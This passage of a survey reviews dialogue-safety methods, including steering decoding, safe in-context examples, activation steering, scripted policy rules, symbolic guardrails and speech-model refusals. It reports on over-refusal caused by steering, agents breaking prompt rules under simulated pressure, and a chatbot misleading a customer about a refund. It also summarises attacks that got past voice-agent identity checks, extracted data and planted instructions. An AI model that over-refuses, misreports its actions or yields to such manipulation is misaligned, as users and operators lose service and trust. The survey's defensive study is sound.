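The "calm" token did better than "safe", even though its makers had not designed it as a safety measure. "Relaxed" barely helped, and its replies contained words from a list of offensive terms more than twice as often as replies without a token, presumably because relaxed comments on Reddit contain a lot of swearing. A developer should therefore test a particular style before using it for safety. Adding the "safe" token to the larger BlenderBot by fine-tuning, rather than training with it from the start, lowered the share of flagged replies only from 10.0% to 8.0%.

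The calm style's benefit disappeared under provocation. On the 180 contexts described earlier, the calm model gave acceptable replies to 60.0%, compared with 62.2% for the same kind of model without a style (a difference of four replies). A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 12 points worse to 8 points better, so the token may have helped a little. But if it had cut unsafe replies by as much as it did on Reddit, the calm model would have given acceptable replies to about 91% of the contexts. The hostile style still worked as intended, with only 21.1% of replies acceptable.

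Another of their tokens, used to steer the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot away from gendered words, shows the same pattern. It cut the share of flagged replies on Reddit from 10.0% to 5.3% but produced only one more acceptable reply to the 180 provocations. The researchers point out that provocation is arguably the wrong test for a method meant to reduce gender bias.

### Banned words

BlenderBot writes a reply by extending its ten most promising partial replies one token at a time. Xu and colleagues blocked any extension that would complete a word or phrase on a list of offensive terms. On Reddit contexts, this lowered the share of flagged replies from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and to 7.9% with another.

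Only 1.7% of plain BlenderBot's replies contained a word from the first list, so most of the replies that the classifier flagged used inoffensive words. No list of obscenities would block "Old people are gross, I agree," for example. Banning the listed words did almost no harm to ordinary conversation, but the researchers saw so little benefit that they dropped the method.

### Combining a wanted and an unwanted model

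Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steered a language model with two others. They trained one, the expert, on harmless online comments and the other, the anti-expert, on toxic ones. For each candidate word $w$, the method computes

$$\tilde{P}(w) \propto P(w)\left(\frac{P^+(w)}{P^-(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $P$ is the main model's probability, $P^+$ the expert's, $P^-$ the anti-expert's, and $\alpha$ the strength of the control. A word becomes less likely if it is more typical of toxic comments than of harmless ones. The method considers only words that the main model already finds plausible, which keeps the other two from introducing nonsense.

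DExperts can reduce the probability of words that no list could ban. In the paper's example, "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the anti-expert gives "her" more weight than "his" as the next word, so DExperts makes "her" less likely.

GPT-2 continued 10,000 harmless openings 25 times each, and an automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. Without control, 52.0% of openings produced at least one toxic continuation. Further training on harmless web text reduced this to 36.0%, and DExperts reduced it to 12.8%. Letting the expert write alone gave 46.4%, so most of the benefit came from the contrast between the two helper models. The smallest version of GPT-2 did just as well in both helper roles, and training the helpers on about 650 comments was enough to match the best earlier method.

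Human raters saw a smaller improvement. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, and found the two equally fluent. All the openings were harmless, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on provocative ones.

Later work applies the idea to chat models. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes an earlier method, SafeDecoding, which fine-tunes a safer copy of the model and combines the copy's probabilities with the original's. The paper's own method replaces the copy with a small model. It builds on a technique for speeding up generation, in which a small model drafts several words ahead and the large model accepts or rejects them. This saves time if the large model accepts most of the words.

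### A classifier inside the generator

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, built the classifier into the chatbot. Director's shared layers process the conversation and the reply so far, then two output layers score every word in the vocabulary. One gives the usual probability that the word comes next. The other estimates the probability that the text is still acceptable with that word added. Director multiplies them:

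$$P(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_{\text{LM}}(w)\, P_{\text{class}}(w)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the weight of the classifier and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because both output layers share the rest of the network, the classifier adds little delay. Director took 0.32 seconds per reply, compared with 0.23 for the plain chatbot and 1.99 for FUDGE, an earlier method that runs a separate classifier on each of the ten most likely words.

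The researchers tested a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot on toxic Wikipedia comments. An independent classifier judged 60.7% of the plain chatbot's replies safe and 90.3% of Director's. Having a classifier choose among several finished replies reached only 74.6%, probably because sometimes none of them was good. Human judges were stricter, rating 54 of 150 plain replies safe and 107 of 150 from Director. The relative reduction in unsafe replies, $R$, is therefore about 75% by the classifier's ratings but 55% by the human ones. Even the lower figure may overstate Director's benefit, since its training data included comments from the same Wikipedia collection.

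### One next word under each method

Suppose a user writes, "I make fun of old people, they are gross," and the chatbot has so far written "Old people are". The table gives invented scores for three possible next words.

| Next word | Plain model | Expert | Anti-expert | Director's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gross | 60% | 10% | 70% | 5% |
| funny | 30% | 40% | 20% | 90% |
| lovely | 10% | 50% | 10% | 95% |

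With $\alpha = 1$, DExperts gives "gross" a score of $0.6 \times 0.1/0.7 \approx 0.09$, "funny" $0.3 \times 0.4/0.2 = 0.6$ and "lovely" $0.1 \times 0.5/0.1 = 0.5$. Dividing each score by the sum of all three gives the probabilities in the next table, which also shows the other methods. A list of obscenities wouldn't include "gross", so we assume the developer has added it.

| Next word | "Gross" banned | DExperts, $\alpha = 1$ | DExperts, $\alpha = 2$ | Director, $\gamma = 1$ |
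|---|---|---|---|---|
| gross | 0% | 7% | 0.3% | 8% |
| funny | 75% | 51% | 32% | 68% |
| lovely | 25% | 42% | 67% | 24% |

Every method makes "gross" unlikely, but three of the four settings make "funny" the most likely word. "Old people are funny" is harmless on its own, but here it adds to the mockery. Doubling $\alpha$ solves the problem only because the invented expert strongly favours "lovely". If the ratio of expert to anti-expert probability were the same for both words, "funny" would stay three times as likely as "lovely" at any $\alpha$, as it was in the plain model.

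### Why good averages fail under provocation

A control token works in much the same way. If the model has learned its training data well, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{conversation}, \text{calm}) \propto P(\text{reply} \mid \text{conversation}) \times P(\text{calm} \mid \text{conversation}, \text{reply})$$

A calm reply can still agree with an insult, as in "Old people are gross, I agree", so the token gives a calm objection no advantage over calm agreement. The plain BlenderBot model already tends to copy the user's words and agree with them. In one test conversation, a user asked how the chatbot felt about "the lesser competent folk". The calm and hostile versions replied in very different tones, but neither objected to the insult. The calm version called the user's question a good one and said it had no opinion, while the hostile version swore at the user.

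Rude wording probably accounts for most unsafe replies to ordinary Reddit contexts. Suppose 16 in every 100 replies are unsafe, 14 because they are rude and 2 because they politely agree with something vile. A token that removes 90% of the rude replies and none of the agreeing ones leaves 3.4 unsafe replies per 100, close to the 3.8% measured for "calm". Now suppose that under provocation 38 in every 100 replies are unsafe, 5 because they are rude and 33 because they agree with the user. The same token leaves 33.5, and a test with 180 contexts would probably not detect the drop from 38.

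The judges also differed, with a classifier rating the Reddit replies and people rating the provoked ones. Classifiers are usually better at recognising insults than at recognising polite agreement, so part of the apparent gain on Reddit may come from replies the classifier failed to flag.

Director did better with hostile messages, perhaps because its training data included labelled replies from conversations in which people provoked chatbots. Its classifier could learn from these replies that agreeing with a bigot is unacceptable, which a tone label can't convey.

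### Safe examples in the prompt

A developer can also show the model how to object. Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023), in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, did this without any training of the chatbot:

1. A small language model converts the current conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Software finds the ten most similar conversations in a collection of 42,000, each of which pairs unsafe messages with constructive replies.
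3. The software puts these examples in the prompt, most similar first, followed by the current conversation.
4. The chatbot continues the text as the other speaker.

The researchers compared this method with others on about 1,000 messages from DiaSafety, a collection designed to draw out unsafe replies. All versions used OPT-6.7B, an open language model from 2022. A classifier scored each reply for safety, another automatic measure estimated whether it fitted the conversation, and GPT-3.5 chose the better of two replies.

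| Method | Safe replies | Replies that fit | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 57.8% | 88.0% | 43% |
| Ten retrieved examples | 77.6% | 87.0% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning on safe replies | 74.2% | 73.5% | 42% |
| Director | 79.8% | 72.0% | 43% |

The examples gave an $R$ of 47%, compared with 52% for Director, but much more relevant replies. When a user claimed that the Chinese will cheat at anything, Director answered, "Your opinion is quite wrong." The model with examples told the user to stop being so negative and added, "The Chinese are not all cheaters." This reply is more conversational, but "not all" concedes part of the stereotype.

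Human judges also mostly preferred the responses generated with examples. On DiaSafety, they found the larger OPT-30B more engaging with examples in 54% of comparisons and without them in 27%. On ProsocialDialog, which supplied the examples, they found the model more engaging without examples by 46% to 35%, despite the paper's claim that examples generally improved engagingness.

Meade and colleagues found similar trends in 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and Vicuna. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, so the examples could add to safety training that a model had already absorbed. A collection of only ten conversations still reduced toxicity substantially. Swapping the safe replies between examples did not worsen the results, which suggests that the models mainly learned to object in general.

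A developer who finds a new kind of failure can therefore write a few good answers and add them to the collection the same day. But the tests covered only toxicity, in conversations of at most two exchanges. It is not known whether an example about opioids and alcohol would prevent a later dangerous answer about medicines.

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) groups this method with self-reminders, which are safety instructions in the system prompt. The two don't always combine well. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama, with prompts designed to defeat their safety training. When the system prompt gave the model a role, such as being a safe assistant, adding examples raised the safety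 rate by 2.0% on average. When it described the task of writing safe replies, examples lowered the rate by 6.6%. The researchers think examples reinforce a role but distract the model from an instruction. These were deliberate attacks, so the results aren't directly comparable with the large gains on OPT, but they are a good reason to test examples with the system prompt the product will use.

### Activation steering

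Activation steering changes the numbers inside the network while it computes a reply. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, ran 32 requests that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones through the model, and recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply. Subtracting the harmless average from the other gives a direction associated with refusing. After scaling that direction to length 1, they added it to the activations:

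$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

Here $x$ is the original activation, $r$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength.

They computed 11 such directions from different kinds of request, including hate speech, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, with a typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical. Yet steering Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B along any of them had nearly the same effect. As the model refused more harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for more information.

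The test exaggerates over-refusal in everyday use, because the model already refused half of the harmless prompts without steering. Still, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that steering made models refuse prompts they would otherwise have accepted. The effect was large in Llama, moderate in Qwen and smaller in Gemma. Joad and colleagues used a strength of 2.5 for Llama and 100 for Gemma, so a developer can't assume that a setting from one model will suit another.

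Steering a model to refuse doesn't have to cause over-refusal. *Steering to Say No* (2026) describes a calibrated form of steering for models that take both images and text. The steered models refused questions outside a chosen subject but rarely refused questions within it. But telling geography from chemistry is probably easier than telling a dangerous request from one that merely looks dangerous. In audio models, according to *AOR-Bench* (2026), steering against over-refusal can also reduce correct refusals.

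SafeInfer adjusts both activations and word probabilities. According to *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, it computes its steering vector from examples of safe replies and preserves the model's general abilities. However, *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) lists SafeInfer among methods that often need extra computation, make models less useful and generalise poorly from one model to another. That paper proposes a rival method, but the differences between Llama and Gemma are consistent with its criticism about generalisation.

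### Wording a fixed action in a pipeline

A neural generation component may write a new sentence from the action it receives or rewrite a template to sound more natural. Xu and colleagues mention earlier work on rewriting offensive sentences as inoffensive ones.

The designs fail differently. Suppose the user has taken OxyContin and asks how many drinks they can have tonight. These invented replies show what could happen if the policy correctly chooses to warn the user and refer them to a pharmacist, and if it wrongly chooses to set an alarm:

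| Generation component | Correct action: warn and refer | Wrong action: set an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Template | "Do not drink alcohol with opioids. Please call a pharmacist." | "Alarm set for 10 p.m." |
| Neural generator | "It's best not to drink much with opioids. A pharmacist can advise you." | "Your alarm is set for 10. Enjoy your evening!" |
| Rewriter | "Maybe go easy on the drinks, and give a pharmacist a ring!" | "All done! I'll wake you at 10." |

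Controlling the wording cannot make any of the replies to the wrong action safe. For example, a token that sets a calm tone would still produce a confirmation of the alarm, only in calm wording.

Even when the action is correct, a template can be unsafe if its author wrote it badly or the system inserts offensive text into it. The neural generator can also weaken the warning, leave out the mention of the pharmacist or add something the policy never chose. The word "much" in its reply suggests that a little alcohol is fine. A generator that also receives the conversation, as SimpleTOD does, can repeat a user's slur or agree with it, which leaves more for Director or retrieved examples to correct.

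A rewriter can spoil an approved sentence, especially if the developer has asked for a cheerful style. But software can compare the new version with the original and send the original if the rewriter has dropped a warning or changed a number. A neural generator has no such fallback unless the developer also writes templates. There seem to be no studies that compare how often templates, rewriters and neural generators produce unsafe replies, so templates are the cautious choice for medical or emergency messages.

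Some controls could make a pipeline less safe. A ban on the word "overdose" would interfere with a warning about overdoses. Steering towards refusal could make the generator decline to confirm a table the system has already booked. Retrieved examples seem more promising, because software can select ones that match the chosen action. For the OxyContin reply, the software could give the generator ten approved warnings to imitate.

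### Which methods work through a closed interface

*CARE* (2025), which introduced the delete-and-retry method that Zhao and colleagues tested, sorts control during generation into changes to the sampling settings, the scores of candidate words, and the context. Training and activation steering require deeper access. Many companies rent their language model through an interface that accepts a prompt and returns only finished text, which rules out most of these methods:

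| Method | What the developer must be able to do | With finished text only |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved examples | Write the prompt | Possible |
| Control tokens | Train the model, then add a token to its input | Impossible, unless the provider offers fine-tuning |
| Banned words | Remove candidate words during generation | Impossible, unless the provider offers a setting for it |
| DExperts | Obtain word probabilities and choose each next word | Impossible |
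| Director | Add an output layer and train it | Impossible |
| Activation steering | Change the activations | Impossible |

Some interfaces return word probabilities as well as text. In 2021, OpenAI's returned the probabilities of the 100 most likely next words, which was enough for Liu and colleagues to steer GPT-3 Ada with DExperts without access to the model's weights. The share of prompts that led to a toxic continuation fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. A shorter list would limit the method. In the example about old people, if the interface returned only the top two words, "gross" and "funny", DExperts could never choose "lovely".

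A pipeline developer may have more options, because the parts can come from different suppliers. A company could rent a large closed model to interpret users' messages and run its own small open model to word the replies. It could then use every method in the table to control the wording, though recognising a question about OxyContin as medical would still depend on the rented model.

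## Dialogue policies, scripted flows and action rules

Controlling the wording can't correct a wrong action, so the system also needs a safeguard earlier, when it chooses what to do. Developers can use ordinary rules to restrict the dialogue policy's choices in a pipeline system, and they can put similar rules around an end-to-end model. The protection these rules give depends largely on whether they check the user's message or the action the system is about to take.

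### One rule and a refund request

A rule for a dialogue policy has three parts. An airline might write:

- **State:** the customer has asked for a refund.
- **Condition:** the customer has already flown part of the journey.
- **Permitted actions:** explain why there is no refund, or hand over to an employee.

Suppose a customer has flown to Rome, decides to skip the return flight and writes, "I'd like my money back for booking 4417." The language understanding component labels this as a refund request and stores the booking number. The software looks up the booking and finds that the customer took the first flight, so the condition holds. A learned policy might give issuing the refund a probability of 70%, explaining 20% and handing over 10%. The rule removes the refund, and the software rescales what is left:

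$$\pi'(a \mid b) = \frac{\pi(a \mid b)}{\sum_{a' \in A(b)} \pi(a' \mid b)} \quad \text{for } a \in A(b)$$

Here $b$ is the belief state together with the database result, $\pi$ the policy's original probability for an action $a$, and $A(b)$ the set of permitted actions. Every other action gets a probability of zero. Explaining now has a probability of 67% and handing over 33%, so the system explains. The probability of a refund on that booking would stay at zero even if the customer pleaded, made threats or claimed authority over the airline.

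Rules can interfere with each other. Suppose a second rule lets the system only check an unverified customer's identity or hand them over to an employee. If an unverified customer asks for a refund on a partly used ticket, handing over is the only action both rules permit. The employee then has to make an identity check that the software could have made. To avoid this, the developer can put the rules in order and have the system apply only the first one whose condition holds.

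### When a misread intent triggers the wrong rule

The airline's rule starts from an intent, so it fails if the language understanding component gets the intent wrong. Suppose the customer writes, "Can you put the Rome money back on my card?" and the component labels this as a request to change payment details. The system then never enters the refund state, so the rule doesn't apply. If the payment flow can also credit a card, the customer may get the refund anyway. The component could also mistake a question about whether an approved refund has arrived for a refund request, and the system could then tell the customer that they aren't entitled to one.

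The developer can fix much of this by attaching the rule to the action. Before the software pays any customer, it checks whether that customer has flown part of the journey, whatever label the message received. The check still depends on the booking number, so if speech recognition turns 4417 into 4470, the software will check the wrong booking and may refund it.

Some safeguards cannot be tied to a specific system action. A reply to someone in a crisis, for example, depends on what the person said, so it can only be as reliable as the component that interprets the message.

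### Confirmations, crisis replies and handovers

The same three-part form covers the other safeguards that pipelines make easy. These examples are invented:

| Safeguard | State | Condition | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required confirmation | Any | The next action spends money or is hard to undo, and the user hasn't confirmed it | Repeat the details and ask |
| Fixed crisis reply | Any | The user mentions suicide | Send the reviewed reply, then offer a person |
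| Handover | Any | The user asks for a person, or the system has failed to understand twice | Transfer the conversation with its log |

A confirmation would let the user catch the wrong booking number if the system reads out the destination and date as well as the number. But the system may mishear the answer, as the Echo speaker did. Having the user confirm by pressing a button or key on a phone is safer because it doesn't rely on the same speech recognition.

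The crisis rule must apply in every state and take priority over the rest of the script. Woebot's script seems to have lacked such a rule. A fixed reply lets a clinician approve the exact words and the phone number in advance. The rule's condition should be broad, so some people who aren't in danger will also receive the reply, such as those who say the traffic is killing them. The reply therefore has to make sense to them too.

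Handing a conversation over to an employee is only a safeguard if one is available to answer. A service that has 50,000 conversations a day and hands over 2% of them needs enough staff to handle 1,000 a day. The log helps the employee see which booking the customer meant and which rule stopped the refund.

### Which reply to abuse works best

A policy that recognises abuse must also choose a reply. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, extended their earlier harassment study to 109 prompts and collected 2,441 replies from the same kinds of system. Crowd workers rated how appropriate each reply would be in a workplace, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

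Polite refusals, such as "That is not something I feel compelled to answer", had the highest average rating, at 0.480. Giving no answer scored 0.445 and telling the user off 0.423, while flirting (0.344) and insulting the user back (0.341) scored lowest. Most of the strategies in between did not differ reliably. The gap between refusing politely and giving no answer is only about a fifth of the standard deviation of the ratings, so many raters must have disagreed with the overall order.

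The best reply also depended on the type of abuse. After sexual demands, raters slightly preferred an evasive answer (0.483) to a polite refusal (0.465). Raters aged 45 and over ranked jokes last, while those aged 25 to 34 ranked them second. However, only 190 raters provided usable information about themselves. A dialogue policy can easily vary its reply with the type of abuse, but most developers won't know the user's age.

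These raters were bystanders, and a reply they approve of may not stop the person who is being abusive. Two experiments tested this directly with Chirpy Cardinal, a Stanford University chatbot that talked to Alexa users as part of an Amazon competition. When a user said something offensive, the chatbot gave one of several scripted replies, and the researchers counted how often the user offended again in the same conversation. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape et al., 2020) reported the first experiment, and *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) reported the second.

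| Scripted reply | Offended again, first experiment | Offended again, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to discuss it | 55% | 92% |
| Decline, using the user's name | 39% | 94% |
| Decline and change the subject | 58% | 47% |
| Decline with the name and change the subject | 35% | 41% |
| Confront the user and change the subject | 57% | 47% |
| Sympathise and change the subject | 46% | 43% |
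| Ask why they said it | 52% | 95% |
| Ask why, using the name | 64% | 95% |

The reply "I'd rather not talk about that, Peter. So, who's your favorite musician?" did best in both experiments, but the results differ on which part of it works. In the first, the name seemed to help and changing the subject did nothing by itself. In the second, changing the subject halved the rate and the name alone made no difference.

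The second experiment is the better guide. It had between 836 and 1,859 conversations for each reply, while the first experiment's error margins imply about 530 at most. Its results also fit a plausible explanation, which is that a bare refusal gives users nothing else to talk about. After a bare refusal, users who offended again nearly always did so in their next message, and the other conversations ended about one turn later. When the chatbot also suggested a new subject, users who stopped being offensive stayed for another 13.5 turns on average. The second experiment's starting rate may be higher because its scripted replies responded only to overtly offensive phrases, whereas the first experiment used a general list of bad words.

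The benefit of using a name is less certain. Only users who had volunteered one could receive those replies, so part of the drop from 47% to 41% may reflect differences between those users and the others.

Li and colleagues warn against choosing a reply by these rates alone. More than half of the offensive messages were sexual, and Alexa has a female voice by default, so changing the subject to music without objecting may give the impression that nobody minds harassment. Dinan and colleagues give a similar warning about judging strategies by repeat offences. In the table, confronting the user before changing the subject was followed by new offences about as often as politely declining and changing it. This suggests that a developer can have the system object to abuse without measurably increasing repeat offences.

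All of this depends on recognising the abuse. In a labelled sample, the rule that triggered the scripted replies caught 64.4% of overtly offensive messages, and 8.3% of the messages it flagged were not overtly offensive. A better ready-made detector may be hard to find. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) collected abuse aimed at three real systems and found it very different from the abuse in commonly used datasets, with more sexual aggression towards the system's persona. The existing detectors it tested all had F1 scores below 90%.

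Without a script, an end-to-end system's response to abuse changes when the developer switches models. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models harmless tasks, such as fixing code, with no system prompt, while a scripted user became more insulting over five turns. By the last turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had unconditionally ended the conversation in 24 of 48 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15, while four models never did. Claude Fable 5 offered to continue in all 48 but did some work on the task in only 7, whereas Grok 4.5 did some work in 44. A company that wants to treat every abusive customer the same way would have to script the response.

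### Putting flows around a language model

Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, describe an open-source toolkit that puts scripted flows between the user and a language model. For each message, it does the following:

1. It finds similar example messages that the developer has written. With these in its prompt, the language model summarises the user's message in a few words, such as "ask for refund". The toolkit calls this summary a canonical form.
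2. If the canonical form matches one of the developer's flows, the flow sets the next step. The flow can also run ordinary code, for instance to look up a booking. If nothing matches, the language model chooses the next step itself.
3. The language model writes a reply that carries out the step. For a political question, the step might be to say that it cannot answer.

This approach rebuilds a pipeline around an end-to-end model. The canonical form serves as the intent, the flow as the policy, and the last step as the generation component. A developer can read the canonical form and the flow in a log. But the rebuilt pipeline can still misinterpret the user, and it is looser than the original in two ways: the model's actions are unrestricted when no flow covers a message, and the model may not follow its instruction exactly in the generation step. The flow should therefore send fixed text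 for a crisis reply.

Rebedea and colleagues tested the toolkit on 231 messages from bank customers, covering 77 narrowly defined intents. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, produced the right canonical form for 77% of messages, or 82% when the software accepted close matches. It produced the right next step for 84%. With one example per intent instead of all the examples, its accuracy on canonical forms fell from 77% to 50%. GPT-3.5-turbo tended to use different phrasing, so it scored 38% on exact matches and 73% on close ones.

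Even with the best result, about one message in six would lead to the wrong step. If mistakes were independent, the system would handle three messages in a row correctly only 59% of the time. Current models would probably do better, and confusing two similar questions about a card is often harmless. Still, a developer should measure this error rate before relying on a flow to stop something dangerous.

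The toolkit also includes safety filters, which ask a language model whether a message or reply is acceptable. With the filters, GPT-3.5-turbo turned away about 99 of 100 harmful requests, up from 93, and text-davinci-003 turned away 97, up from 24. The filters also blocked 2% of helpful requests with GPT-3.5-turbo and 5% with text-davinci-003.

Rebedea and colleagues advise against using the toolkit alone, especially for safety, and recommend combining it with a safety-trained model. They also estimate that it roughly triples the cost and delay of a reply, because its three steps need separate model calls and each depends on the one before. Running a check only when the model tries to act avoids most of the added cost and delay.

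### Checking the action itself

*Symbolic guardrails* are checks in ordinary program code that run before an agent's tool call takes effect. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied how many safety requirements such code could enforce. A developer needs requirements precise enough to check, but only seven of 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security had them. In 49, the designers gave the agent no safety instructions and expected it to behave sensibly.

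The researchers examined three policies sentence by sentence. Two came with existing benchmarks, one for an airline's customer service agent and one for a car's voice assistant. The researchers had language models write the third, for an assistant that works with medical records. They set aside sentences that weren't requirements on the agent and judged that code could enforce 74% of the rest (42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant).

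Most of the 93 enforceable requirements needed only simple checks on a tool call, such as whether the customer owns the ticket. Others needed a confirmation controlled by software or a pre-written message after the action. Only five needed anything more complicated, such as blocking every other tool until the user has logged in.

Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without the checks. In both cases, the agent had the full policy in its prompt.

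| Agent | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks, violations fell to zero in every row. This follows from the design, because the researchers counted only violations that the checks block. The results are more useful as a measure of how often agents broke rules written in their prompts. Without the checks, the medical agent broke a rule in 62% of 50 tasks when simulated users tried to make it do so.

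The gains in completed tasks are less certain. The airline test had only 50 tasks, so the improvement with GPT-4o is six tasks and could be chance. The medical agent's gain is statistically reliable, but the researchers had also redesigned its tools. With the original tools and no checks, it completed 64% of tasks. The gain over that is only three points and may also be chance. The car assistant's gain of 13 points is the clearest. The checks at least don't seem to make agents less useful.

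Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message helps. When a check blocks a call, the message includes the rule the call would have broken, so the agent can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result. Developers who move a rule from a pipeline to an agent should therefore return a reason with the refusal.

### What a rule cannot observe

A rule guarantees only what its code can check. The airline's software can block a refund for a flight that the customer has taken, but the model can still write, "I've refunded your ticket," because writing that involves no tool call for the software to check. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled.

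A template can cover the message that follows an action, since the software can insert the real status of the refund. The rest of the conversation remains free text. Hong and colleagues judged several requirements unenforceable, including keeping a neutral tone, not inventing information and asking questions in a set order. The developer needs other safeguards for these, such as training or a safety filter on the reply.

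Sometimes a developer can replace a vague requirement with a stricter one. For example, one airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues propose blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly "compensation". This check is enforceable, but the tool would stay blocked for a customer who writes "You owe me for the hotel", and the agent could still promise money it cannot pay.

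A check can also rely on information that the model supplies. To confirm that a customer owns a ticket, Hong and colleagues added the customer's ID to the tool call and compared it with the owner's ID in the database. If the model takes that ID from the conversation, an attacker who knows the owner's ID could pass the check. Software can prevent this by taking the ID from the user's login instead.

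### Query access and raw records

In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) tested the effect of having software keep such information away from the model. They built voice agents for a bank, an IT support desk and a logistics company, using seven models that take in audio. They compared agents that could read customers' records directly with agents that could only send queries through an intermediate layer. Through this layer, the bank's agent, for instance, passes the caller's phone number and security answer to a function. If both are correct, the function returns a token that the agent needs for every later request.

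A GPT-4o attacker then tried to manipulate each agent for up to ten turns, under five personas such as an impatient customer or a fake employee. A language model judged whether the agent had complied. The table gives the range of success rates across the seven models:

| Attack | Agent reads raw records | Agent sends queries |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past the identity check | 9–18% | 0% |
| Extracting private data | 14–28% | 0% |
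| Gaining extra privileges | 6–28% | 3–15% |
| Planting false instructions | 4–19% | 7–15% |
| Wasting the agent's time | 37–72% | 45–71% |

The zeros occur because the agent never receives the correct security answer, so it can't reveal it or be persuaded that a wrong answer is close enough. A caller who already has the right answer would still get through, so the result doesn't mean the identity check is unbreakable.

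Restricting access was less effective against attacks that misuse actions the agent is allowed to take. Attempts to gain privileges succeeded less often with all seven models, but attempts to plant false instructions succeeded more often with five of them. Small differences deserve little weight because the paper describes 50 attempts per model for each type of attack, yet many of the published rates don't correspond to a whole number of attempts out of 50.

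The instructions may cause part of the remaining weakness. The bank agent's prompt barred it from ever refusing to help or redirecting customers to other channels, which also discourages handing a suspicious caller to an employee. Li and colleagues recommend limits on repeated requests, monitoring during the conversation and escalation to a human operator, but they didn't test these measures. Software can enforce some of them without interpreting what the caller says, by counting password resets per account, ending calls that go on too long, and holding every credit limit increase until an employee approves it.

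## Speech pipelines and speech-to-speech models

Li and colleagues attacked only voice agents that take in audio directly, so their tests can't show whether a cascade would have resisted the same callers better. Other researchers have compared the two architectures. Voice suits this comparison because a developer can build either architecture around the same backbone. In a speech cascade, the backbone reads a transcript, which is the kind of input its safety training covered. An end-to-end speech model gives the backbone the sound as lists of numbers instead, and the training may have no effect on how it responds to them.

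### The same backbone with and without a transcript

In *VoiceBench*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) used a speech synthesiser to read out the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. They gave the spoken requests to ten voice assistants, and also gave the written requests to those that accepted text.

| System | Backbone | Refused in text | Refused in speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade with Llama | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96.54% | 98.08% |
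| Cascade with GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 98.27% | 98.27% |
| LLaMA-Omni | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98.46% | 11.35% |
| DiVA | Llama-3-8B | 99.23% | 98.27% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen-7B | 96.73% | 96.73% |
| VITA | Mixtral-8x7B | 95.19% | 26.73% |
| Mini-Omni2 | Qwen2-0.5B | 92.88% | 57.50% |
| Mini-Omni | Qwen2-0.5B | 86.35% | 37.12% |
| Moshi | Helium | – | 44.23% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | – | 98.65% |

The Llama cascade and LLaMA-Omni come closest to a controlled experiment. Both use the same backbone and the speech recogniser Whisper, but the cascade refused 510 of the spoken requests and LLaMA-Omni refused 59. The cascade uses all of Whisper to produce a transcript, while LLaMA-Omni uses only its encoder, which converts sound into numbers that an adapter feeds to the backbone.

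Failure to understand the speech is unlikely to explain why LLaMA-Omni lost most of its refusals. DiVA did about equally well on everyday spoken questions (3.67 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for LLaMA-Omni), and both models were close to guessing on spoken multiple-choice questions, yet DiVA refused 98% of the spoken requests.

Differences in training are a better explanation. The DiVA paper's title describes "distilling" a voice assistant without instruction training data. In distillation, one model learns to reproduce another's behaviour, so a speech model distilled from a safe text model can learn its refusals as well as its answers. LLaMA-Omni's developers instead tuned the backbone further, after which it followed about 57% of the instructions in written requests with formatting rules, compared with 80% for the same backbone in the cascade. If the spoken examples in that tuning were all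 harmless and all received helpful answers, the model may have learned to answer any spoken request, which would also explain why it still refused in text. Nobody has confirmed this by retraining LLaMA-Omni with spoken refusals, though, and Qwen2-Audio's identical rates in text and speech suggest that distillation isn't the only way to preserve refusals.

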